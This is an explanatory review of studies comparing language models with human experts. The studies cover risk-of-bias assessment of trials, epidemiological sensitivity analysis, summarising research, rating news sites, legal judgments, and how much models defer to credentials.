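### How RoB 2 and GRADE work

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, released the current version of its risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, in 2019. Reviewers use it to judge whether flaws in a randomised trial could have distorted a result. It covers five domains:

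1. Randomisation: did chance decide who got which treatment, and could the staff enrolling patients foresee the next assignment?
2. Deviations from the intended treatment: did patients or doctors depart from the plan in ways that could affect the result?
3. Missing outcome data: did patients drop out, and could this have depended on how they were doing?
4. Measurement of the outcome: could knowing who got the treatment have influenced whoever measured the outcome?
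5. Selection of the reported result: did the researchers pick it from several analyses after seeing the data?

Within each domain, the reviewer answers several signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A flow chart then turns the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". For example, if staff could see the next assignment before enrolling a patient, the randomisation domain is rated "high risk". If the paper doesn't mention this and the groups look similar at the start, the rating is "some concerns". The overall rating is normally the worst of the five domain ratings, although several ratings of "some concerns" can lead to an overall rating of "high risk".

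Reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise results, signs that some studies went unpublished, or patients and outcomes that differ from those in the question. They can raise it for observational evidence if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. RoB 2 ratings inform the judgement about risk of bias, so a model that rates trials too strictly could lower the certainty rating for a whole body of evidence.

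### Models compared with human raters

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) made the most informative comparison, in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*. They picked 50 trials at random from 50 published reviews. A panel of three people rated the trials' risk of bias without seeing the review authors' ratings, and ChatGPT-o3 rated it from the full papers. The median kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.33 between o3 and the panel, and 0.28 between the panel and the review authors.

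On this median, which combines the five domains and the overall rating, o3 appears to agree with the panel at least as closely as the review authors did. On the overall rating alone, o3 agreed with the panel less than the review authors did, with a kappa of 0.23 compared with 0.36. Fifty trials are too few to establish either difference. o3 was also the strictest, rating 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors.

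Two other studies report agreement by domain. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three trained reviewers on 40 trials. Half the assessments concerned the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and half the effect of adhering to it. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, compared o3-mini-high with Cochrane's published ratings of 29 trials. They merged "some concerns" with "high risk", which makes agreement more likely.

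| Domain | o3 and panel, kappa (Gandhi and colleagues) | Review authors and panel, kappa (same study) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reviewers (Huang and colleagues) | o3-mini-high and Cochrane (Lai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 85% | 62% |
| Deviations from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 65% (assigned), 55% (sticking to it) | 76% |
| Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 84% | 78% |
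| Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% | 88% |
| Selection of result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 94% | 69% |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | 65% (assigned), 70% (sticking to it) | 83% |

Models do better with the older version of the tool, RoB 1, which has no signalling questions or flow charts. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 100 trials that reviewers had rated with RoB 1 and another 100 rated with RoB 2. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 but only from 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of trials. Gemini had the highest kappa on RoB 2 even though it identified only 5% of the trials that reviewers had rated high risk, while o3 identified 55%. A slightly higher kappa is therefore a poor reason to choose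 one of these models over another.

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, told GPT-4o that it was a professional systematic review researcher and gave it only the methods text of 75 trials. Its overall risk-of-bias rating (RoB 1) matched that of Cochrane reviewers for 51% of trials, compared with 37% expected by chance. The ratings for randomisation alone matched for 79%. GPT-4o was more lenient than the reviewers, rating 30 trials as high risk compared with their 53. All the models in these studies are now more than a year and a half old.

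### Missing documents or missing judgment?

To tell whether a trial's investigators selected which result to report, a reviewer needs the protocol, the plan written before the trial began. Nyrhi's team found that the models failed to retrieve public protocols even after correctly identifying a trial's registration number. When the team filled in the human rating for the selection domain wherever a protocol was missing, kappa for that domain rose to 0.95 for o3 and 0.96 for DeepSeek. Most of that increase was automatic, because the team had copied in the same human ratings it was comparing against.

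Better evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose reviewers, like Claude, read only the papers' main text. Agreement on selection was 94%, the highest of any domain. Missing documents probably explain much of the trouble with that domain in other studies, but they don't explain the poor overall ratings. After Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the human ratings, overall kappa went from 0.06 to 0.05 for o3 and from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, likewise found that having a protocol or register entry made little difference.

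o3's judgment failed most clearly on deviations from treatment. The reviewer has to decide whether patients switched treatments because of the trial or would have done so anyway, and whether enough of them switched to matter. Gandhi's panel rated four trials high risk in this domain. o3 rated none of those four high risk, but it gave that rating to three trials that the panel had rated low.

Lai's team sorted o3-mini-high's 74 disagreements with Cochrane by cause. In 19, the model and the reviewers had taken different facts from the paper, and in the other 55 they had judged the same facts differently. The sorting relied on the model's written explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its ratings. Many of these disagreements involved specific wording. For example, if a paper never used the phrase "allocation concealment", the model tended to answer "some concerns", even where the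 paper described centralised randomisation. Human reviewers inferred low risk in such cases, because a central office that hands out assignments one at a time keeps them hidden from local staff.

Some errors occurred after the model had extracted the right facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly extracted a statement that a psychologist had generated the sequence with Excel's random-number function, then answered that there was no information about how the sequence was generated. It gave the reviewers' answer to 83% of signalling questions but sometimes ignored the flow chart when rating a domain, often choosing "some concerns". When Huang's team ran its answers through the flow chart in a spreadsheet, agreement on deviations in the trials about sticking to treatment rose from 55% to 95%.

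The 95% score is weak evidence that the model knows the facts but skips the procedure. The reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have scored the same. The rise from 76% to 85% on measurement is more convincing, because the reviewers' ratings varied more there.

o3 was much better at the last step. In the ratings that Gandhi's team published, its overall rating equals its worst domain rating for all 50 trials. The original review authors broke this pattern twice, once by rating a trial high risk in one domain and low risk overall. Since o3 combined its ratings correctly, its disagreements with the panel must have started inside the domains.

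### When trained reviewers disagree

Trained reviewers often disagree with each other, so a low kappa against one set of human ratings is weak evidence that a model is wrong. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026), a letter to a journal, objects to treating Cochrane's ratings as the right answers. It cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached an overall kappa of just 0.16. Their kappa in the deviations domain was 0.04, about the same as o3 and Gandhi's panel. Compared with those reviewers, the models in Nyrhi's study did only a little worse.

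People can do better than 0.16, so the objection goes too far if it treats that figure as a limit. Members of Gandhi's panel had a kappa of 0.56 on the overall rating before they discussed their ratings, and Huang's reviewers, who had trained together for a week, reached 0.57. People who settle on a shared reading of the rules can apply it fairly consistently, and much of the disagreement between teams may come from different readings. Models are less consistent. When the same model rated the same trials twice with RoB 2 in Nyrhi's study, the kappa between its two sets of ratings was between 0.34 and 0.52.

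Human disagreement also makes some favourable comparisons look better than they are. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude's 83% accuracy on signalling questions is comparable to or better than human reliability, citing the same 0.16. But the two numbers can't be compared, because 83% is raw agreement on single questions and 0.16 is a kappa for the overall rating.

Rose and colleagues argue that a model with modest agreement with human raters could still save work. Normally two people rate each trial and a third settles disagreements. If the two agree 81% of the time, this takes 2.19 human ratings per trial. Replacing one of them with GPT-4o reduces that to 1.49. The arithmetic is right, but a random rater that agreed with the human 37% of the time would reduce it to 1.63. Most of the saving therefore comes from removing a person, and none of it depends on whether the model's ratings are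 correct.

Errors in a consistent direction are also worse than random errors, because they can shift the GRADE rating for a whole review. o3 and GPT-4o erred in opposite directions, and the way each was tested probably contributed. o3 was instructed to use only what the papers reported, while the human panel also looked up trial registries. GPT-4o was not given the results sections, where problems such as heavy dropout would appear.

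### A drug study from start to finish

RoB 2 applies only to randomised trials. For an observational study, epidemiologists often start by describing the ideal trial that would have answered the same question, then look for ways the study differs from it. In the ideal trial of a drug, patients are randomly assigned to receive it or not, follow-up starts on the day of assignment, and patients stay in their assigned group whatever happens to them afterwards.

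Suppose a study follows 2,000 patients for a year from diagnosis and reports that a drug cuts the risk of death by two thirds. Doctors prescribed the drug to 1,000 of them at diagnosis, and the other 1,000 never took it. The study counts patients as users only once they have taken the drug for six months. An epidemiologist might work through it like this:

1. **Immortal time.** Forty patients who were prescribed the drug died before completing six months, and the study counts them as non-users. The ideal trial would keep them in the drug group, so the epidemiologist moves them back.
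2. **Confounding by indication.** This bias arises when the reasons for prescribing a drug also affect the outcome. Half of the patients without a prescription were frail, compared with a fifth of those with one, so the epidemiologist compares frail patients with frail patients and the rest with the rest.
3. **Sensitivity analysis.** The epidemiologist asks how strong some other, unmeasured difference would have to be to explain what is left.

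The risk ratio, which is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, changes a lot in the first two steps:

| Comparison | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 72 of 960 (7.5%) | 240 of 1,040 (23.1%) | 0.33 |
| Grouped by prescription at diagnosis | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.56 |
| Frail patients only | 48 of 200 (24%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.80 |
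| Other patients only | 64 of 800 (8%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 0.80 |

For the third step, the epidemiologist can use the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. If an unmeasured factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of death by *b*, it can distort the risk ratio (RR) by a factor of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). The E-value is the strength at which this maximum equals the observed ratio when *a* and *b* are the same:

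E² / (2E − 1) = RR, which gives E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula needs a ratio above 1, so 0.80 first becomes 1 / 0.80, or 1.25. The E-value is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or 1.81. To explain away the remaining effect, an unmeasured factor would have to be at least 1.81 times as common among patients without a prescription and multiply the risk of death by at least 1.81, if the two associations are equally strong. Frailty was 2.5 times as common among these patients and tripled the risk. Another factor as strong as frailty, perhaps disease severity, could easily account for the remaining effect.

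Someone who skipped the first two steps and put the published ratio into the formula would correctly calculate an E-value of 5.6 but wrongly conclude that the result was very robust. The E-value measures how well a result withstands confounding, not whether a study has put 40 deaths in the wrong group. The same mistake could affect the GRADE rating. A risk ratio below 0.5 usually counts as a large effect, so a reviewer who believed the published figure might raise the evidence from low to moderate. A risk ratio of 0.80 would not justify that change.

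### How models handle these steps

Models can calculate E-values without being given the formula. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) tested four models, each in the role of an epidemiologist, on 11 E-values from four published observational studies. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 11 right, and DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

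The models also had to say whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each result. DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. The other three mostly gave more sceptical answers when the E-value was lower. A study on smoking and lung scarring had dismissed confounding for all three of its results, whose E-values ran from 1.83 to 3.69, but ChatGPT and Claude called it unlikely only for the strongest result.

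No cut-off separates safe E-values from unsafe ones, because the plausible confounders differ from study to study. ChatGPT called confounding "highly likely" for a result with an E-value of 1.321, from a study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival, but only "possibly" responsible for one with an E-value of 1.32, from a study of weight loss and back pain. An epidemiologist could defend this difference, since drug studies are prone to confounding by indication. But when the models listed possible confounders for the Alzheimer's study, ChatGPT named diet, sleep and stress, while the other three all named disease severity, the most obvious reason a doctor might prescribe differently.

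The models received each study's effect estimate and measured confounders, but no information about when follow-up began or who counted as a user. The test therefore covers only the last step of the drug example, so a model could pass it and still report 5.6.

*EPIQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 1,432 multiple-choice questions about research articles, mostly on tropical diseases. Wei's team gave it to 15 models. On questions whose answers appear in the article, the best score was 94%. Questions that require combining several findings were harder, and only four models scored above 70% on them without being asked to reason step by step. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking did best with 82%, rising to 87% with step-by-step reasoning. On questions about the authors' conclusions, with the discussion section removed, the top score was 81%.

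That top score came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, which suggests that scores depend on something besides knowledge of epidemiology. The prompt said that a question might have one, several or no correct answers, but the harder questions all had exactly one, and a model got no credit if it also selected a wrong option. Mistral-7B rarely selected extra options, while GPT-4o mini often did.

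Some of the content also has little to do with epidemiological method. One sample question is about which immune response distinguishes dogs that survive rabies from dogs that die. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate epidemiological reasoning from general ability to read scientific papers. No epidemiologists took the test for comparison, so it is unclear whether 87% is above or below an expert's score.

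### Summaries that claim too much

Standards of evidence also govern how far a conclusion may extend beyond the people studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing it from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

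For example, one study reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns a correlation into a cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a milder change, from "was frequent" to "is common", which would mislead few readers, but the method counts both changes as overgeneralisation.

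Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts with the originals. The share with a broad conclusion was higher in the summaries by 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67 for DeepSeek and 56 to 73 for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the prompt. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. For 100 full articles, the study also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. The prompts did not assign the models a role, and an instruction to write as a medical expert might have changed these results. The newest models tested date from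 early 2025.

Their counts also show that this norm varies widely between fields. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and, judging by the totals, in 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals. They appeared in 65% to 80% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical papers, which is closer to the rate in general science abstracts than in medical ones.

### What the written rules leave out

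Even RoB 2 requires knowledge that its guidance doesn't include. Huang and colleagues quote a Cochrane review that assessed a trial whose report didn't say whether the assignments were concealed. The reviewers assumed they were, because an experienced investigator and trial network had run the study, and added that "these details were likely omitted for word-count purposes". RoB 2's guidance allows some inferences of this kind, which is one use of the answer "probably yes". But it doesn't list the investigators reviewers can trust in this way, so reviewers learn that from working in the field.

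Huang's reviewers made no such allowance, and they agreed with Cochrane on randomisation for 80% of trials. Gandhi prompted o3 to avoid speculation, so some of its strictness may come from applying RoB 2 without adding anything to the text. This can't explain the error about Excel's random-number function, because the written rule was clear and the paper contained the answer.

Models tend to match people best where a tool leaves little to decide. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on four appraisal tools, and agreement was very high on the two with well-defined criteria, PEDro and CASP. High agreement on such checklists shows that a model can apply rules to a paper, but it is little evidence that the model knows a field's unwritten norms, because a newcomer with the checklist could do well too. RoB 2 is a better test of that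 knowledge because it depends more on those norms, but disagreements on it are harder to interpret. For example, a model that does not assume a famous team did its work properly will match Cochrane's ratings less often, but may judge the trial better.

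## Whether a model's verdict rests on the experts' reasons

Researchers can test whether a model's verdict depends on the same evidence as the experts' verdict (procedure match) by editing the model's input. They change the evidence and keep the style, then restore the evidence and change the style, and see which edit changes the verdict.

### One study, two edits

Suppose the methods section of a drug study reads, "We followed 2,000 patients from diagnosis and compared those who began the drug that day with everyone else." A researcher could edit it in two ways:

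- New evidence, same style: "We followed 2,000 patients from diagnosis and compared those who completed six months on the drug with everyone else."
- Same evidence, new style: "So we tracked 2,000 people from the day they got diagnosed, and looked at who started the drug right then and who didn't."

The six-month rule brings in immortal time, so an epidemiologist would reject that comparison. The chatty version describes the original design and deserves the original verdict. Combining the two edits gives a fourth version, which is both flawed and chatty. Suppose a model reads each version 100 times and calls the timing of the comparison sound this often:

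| | Journal prose | Chatty prose |
|---|---|---|
| Groups set on the day of diagnosis | 90% | 55% |
| Groups set after six months on the drug | 80% | 45% |

Changing the evidence moves the verdict by 10 points, while changing the style moves it by 35. Someone who tested only the sound study in journal prose would miss this, because the model agrees with epidemiologists 90% of the time in that case.

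The model might react to the phrase "six months" rather than to the flaw, so another edited version should use the phrase harmlessly, perhaps by mentioning that patients received a newsletter for six months. Experts should also read the same versions, because style can be legitimate evidence. The gravitational-wave physicists who ignored a paper attacking their detectors did so partly because of its style. A simulated physicist should respond to style about as much as real ones do.

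Researchers often present equivocal trial results as positive in medical abstracts, a practice known as spin. Yun (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models and found that spin swayed all of them more than it swayed human experts. The models also carried the spin into plain-language summaries. They could generally recognise spin but did not reliably allow for it when interpreting a trial, although suitable prompts reduced its effect.

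### News sites and "epistemia"

The best-known study of the basis for models' verdicts is about journalism. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models label 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers compared the labels with ratings from NewsGuard, whose staff assess outlets on criteria such as editorial standards, corrections and openness about ownership. For 916 of the sites, they also had ratings from a similar organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check.

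The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites: GPT-4o mini wrongly called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Measured against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the models were often more than 90% accurate on sites with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

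This asymmetry has at least two innocent explanations. A model that readily labels sites unreliable will catch nearly all the bad ones but also mislabel many good ones, whatever it bases its verdicts on. And a homepage seldom shows how an outlet handles corrections, so the models lacked some of the evidence behind NewsGuard's ratings. The political pattern is harder to explain innocently. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models labeled right-leaning ones unreliable more often than others. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, and that this leads the models to treat ordinary conservative journalism as unreliable.

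To see what the models were responding to, the researchers also had them list keywords justifying each verdict, keywords from the page that had determined it, and keywords summarising the page. The models listed words such as "transparency" and "local news" for reliable sites, and "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden for unreliable ones. The summary keywords for the two groups overlapped heavily, so the sites seemed to cover similar topics in different ways.

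These lists are weaker evidence than they look. A model that calls a site unreliable and then writes "misinformation" about it is nearly repeating its verdict. Politicians' names may well be more common on unreliable sites, but that doesn't show that the names influenced the verdict. Changing the names would be more informative. If replacing "Trump" with the name of a little-known senator changed the model's verdict from unreliable to reliable, the name would clearly matter.

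Gemini scored 0.78 on F1 when given only a site's web address and 0.86 when given the full page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the page. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most members of a category and rarely puts other sites in it. A program that gave every site the same label would score at most 0.68, so the models clearly had some information about these sites beforehand.

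A professional fact-checker would also recognise many outlets by name, and reputation is reasonable evidence, but GPT-4o mini scored almost the same whether or not it could see the page. Even with the page, it may have relied partly on memory, since homepages usually display the outlet's name. Putting an outlet's text under an invented name could separate the effect of memory from that of the text.

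Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", which they define as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". In a later essay, Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply the term more to the reader, who receives a finished answer and feels informed without having weighed anything. The term is a useful name for a real risk. The team has expressed varying confidence in its answers to the separate question of whether models judge by surface plausibility.

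In the preprint *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues wrote that word associations "replace contextual reasoning" in the models. In the abstract published in October 2025, they wrote only that such associations "could influence evaluations". This more cautious claim is the one the data support. In the body of the article, however, they still describe models as replacing human judgment with statistical approximation. One of the researchers went further in Scientific American, writing that models match people for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

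The comparison with people doesn't support the strong version either, because the people weren't experts. Fifty Italian volunteers and programs running on Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 31 Italian news sites by the same procedure, which began with ranking criteria by importance. The volunteers' verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first, but Gemini also ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might. The volunteers usually put ownership last or left it out, and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, which suggests that they relied more on style than Gemini did. However, the rankings may not reflect what decided the verdicts for either group. All the models are now old, and the ratings themselves are the only professional comparison for any of them.

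### A ruling with the wrong law in it

In law, a ruling can reach an acceptable result and still fail because its reasons are bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. Each wrote a judgment on an invented case, and the examination's jury marked the results. Passing required 50 points and no fundamental errors.

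| | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total from the jury | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total from GPT-4o as grader | 100 | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The jury members admitted that the texts had at first seemed legally sound, and that GPT-4.1's could almost have passed for a professional's work. On closer reading, they found that GPT-4.1 had cited only the provisions already named in the case description, added irrelevant rulings, and invented a problem that was not in the case. Claude had cited articles that do not exist, but the jury considered its decision on the appeal formally correct. An examiner who checked only the outcome would have given Claude credit for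 an answer that its reasons did not support.

The jury knew that machines had written the texts, which may have made it harsher. But it also gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 out of 10 for language, so a general prejudice against AI doesn't easily explain a zero for law. The poor legal results were partly due to the search tool that supplied the models with provisions and past rulings. It selected passages by similar wording, and Karp and colleagues acknowledge that it could return passages from unrelated statutes that shared a vocabulary.

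As a grader, GPT-4o missed nearly all of this. Although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave every text 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions. Its scores for the best and worst judgments differed by 5 points, while the jury's differed by 29. It agreed more closely with the jury on language, where its marks for GPT-4.1 and Claude were within a point of the jury's, but language carried only a third as many marks as the law.

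### The weight of an expert's name

Endorsement experiments keep the question fixed and change only who is said to have answered it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions followed by a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. The endorsed answer was right half the time, at random.

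On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test that gives a passage with each question, the models were wrong about 11% of the time without any endorsement. They followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from nine experts and 16% when it came from nine other models. The experts' label therefore raised the error rate by roughly 25 percentage points, and the other models' label raised it by about 5. On a set of moral questions, the models followed wrong experts 64% of the time and wrong models 39%. Endorsements by friends had about the same effect as endorsements by models.

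An endorser's seniority also affects a model's answer. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical, legal and medical questions, and attributed an answer to people at four levels of seniority. Endorsements from more senior people generally had a larger effect, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 percentage points of accuracy when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and 36 points when a board-certified physician did.

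Taking an expert's word can be reasonable. A model that is right 89% of the time has odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of its own answer. If a domain expert is right 90% of the time, that expert's disagreement carries a likelihood ratio of 9 against the model's answer, which makes the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If nine such experts disagreed independently, the answer would almost certainly be wrong. By this arithmetic, a model that treated the line about nine experts as true should have changed its answer almost every time, so the models in the first experiment must have discounted the line somewhat.

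Anyone can type a credential into a prompt, and a credential contains no argument. The experiments show that a model's verdict can rest partly on a credential, and that the model does not reliably detect when the credentialed answer conflicts with a passage it was given. Real communities also use reputation. Physicists left a paper by Joe Weber unread, but they had followed his work for years before they stopped reading him.

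Mammen and colleagues also compared a model's activations for correct answers written like a professor's with those for correct answers written like a high-school student's, with no label on either. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the model did better on questions where an expert had endorsed a wrong answer. This suggests that an expert's writing style and an expert label have partly overlapping effects inside these models.

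### Experts recognise patterns too

Defenders of models can answer much of this by pointing out that human experts also work largely by recognising patterns. An experienced doctor often sees what is wrong with a patient before being able to say why, and the reasons in the notes may be a tidy reconstruction. If so, it is unfair to demand that a model reach its verdicts by explicit reasoning, and calling its method "statistical" is not by itself an objection.

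*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) is the best test of this reply so far, because it measures where pattern recognition works and where it fails in both lawyers and models. Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. Because the parties had written the clause, the right answer didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59% of the time. Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1) averaged 88%.

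Arbel and Hoffman then gave the models only the contract's title, and the models still scored 68%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. For a lawyer's fee agreement, the models did as well without the text as with it, because the hidden clause was the usual one. For a concert booking, in which the agency kept its commission even if the show never happened, accuracy without the text fell almost to chance. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy dropped to 60%. They describe the models as "excessively obstinate".

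A larger set of 119 contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, shows the same division. The models recovered 93.6% of the clauses that followed the normal legal or commercial default and 59.8% of those that reversed it. All six models missed the same five clauses, all of which reversed a default. One let a company pass on its licence to anyone without asking the owner. Another model classified the clauses as usual or unusual, so the exact figures are uncertain.

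The 59.8% is the most interesting of these numbers because a reader who only recited standard terms would get almost none of the unusual clauses right. The models must have taken a good deal from the particular contract. In a separate set of disputes, chosen because models tended to get them wrong, showing the contract raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 26% to 49%. The text clearly affected the answers, but it only raised accuracy to about chance.

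Familiarity misled the lawyers in much the same way. In a dispute over bottles that a tea company had forecast it would need and then refused to take, lawyers did worse than lay readers. Many of the lawyers assumed that only signed purchase orders created a duty to pay, which is probably the industry's normal rule, but this contract also covered forecasts. The models did better than the lawyers on that question, but none of the 84 runs that answered it correctly also got the next question, about the price, right. In 81 of them, the model chose the price printed prominently in the contract's first section.

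So the reply refutes the claim that pattern recognition disqualifies a model, since these models used it to outperform lawyers. But it's still necessary to test whether a model follows the experts' procedure. Experts and models can both do well on ordinary cases by knowing what is usual, so a high score on a mostly ordinary set of cases doesn't show which of them would notice an exception. Experts' descriptions of their own reasoning don't settle the matter either, but the same edits can be used to test experts.

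### Precedent and sympathy

One experiment has tested such edits on both judges and a model. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the lower court's decision followed precedent and whether the defendant was described sympathetically.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, the same pattern law students had shown. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, and Posner and Saran could not get the model to behave more like the judges by changing the prompt. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the size of the judges' response to sympathy is uncertain.

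GPT-4o had the better procedure by the law's written standards. Judges are supposed to follow precedent, and few would cite a defendant's likeability in an opinion. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School account of a lecture from April 2026, reports that Posner calls this written version the "official story" of law. Models learn from published opinions, which contain the official story and leave out much of what moved the judge. Posner reported that in a later experiment on which state's or country's law should govern a case, judges were inconsistent and sometimes mistaken, while the AI models applied the rules without error.

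Posner doesn't take this as a reason to replace judges, and asked the audience whether they would want law students on the bench. Judges who bend a rule for a sympathetic defendant may be biased, or they may sense when the rule produces an injustice, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A lawyer predicting how a particular court will rule needs a simulated judge whose decisions are affected by sympathy. For checking whether a draft ruling follows precedent, it helps that sympathy doesn't affect GPT-4o's decisions.

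### What a written explanation can prove

A model's explanation may not show what led to its verdict, though reading it is much easier than editing the model's evidence. The explanation is more text from the same system, which can produce a plausible legal argument for a verdict whatever led to it. Posner said in the lecture that it is "not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for an AI system's decisions. The votes that Gürdal and Torul inferred from models' economic arguments have this problem too, as well as noisy scoring.

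Written reasons can influence a model's verdict only if the model writes them first. Loru and colleagues' prompt listed the rating before the keywords. If the models followed that order, the keywords could not have influenced the rating, and the models produced them from text that already included it. Even reasons written before a verdict may not affect it. The first line of a page might make "unreliable" the likely verdict, and the model might then write three paragraphs of reasons and give that verdict whatever they contained.

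The endorsement experiments can't show whether models report being influenced. Bajaj and Tiganj allowed only "yes" or "no", and Mammen's team read the answers directly from the models' output probabilities. Four of the models in Mammen's study were reasoning models, but they couldn't write out their reasoning, so the finding that they were as easily swayed as the others may not hold in normal use. Repeating the experiment with written explanations would be simple. If a model switches its answer when nine experts disagree, but explains the new answer entirely from the passage, its explanation omits the experts' influence.

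A model's explanation is better evidence that a verdict is bad than that it is good. Claude's judgment in the Polish examination cited articles that do not exist, which is enough to show that its written argument fails, however the model reached its decision. If every citation had been correct, a reader would know that a sound argument for the decision exists. That is enough for some purposes, since a court can check the argument and adopt it. But the reader still wouldn't know whether the model would decide differently if the law or the facts were different.

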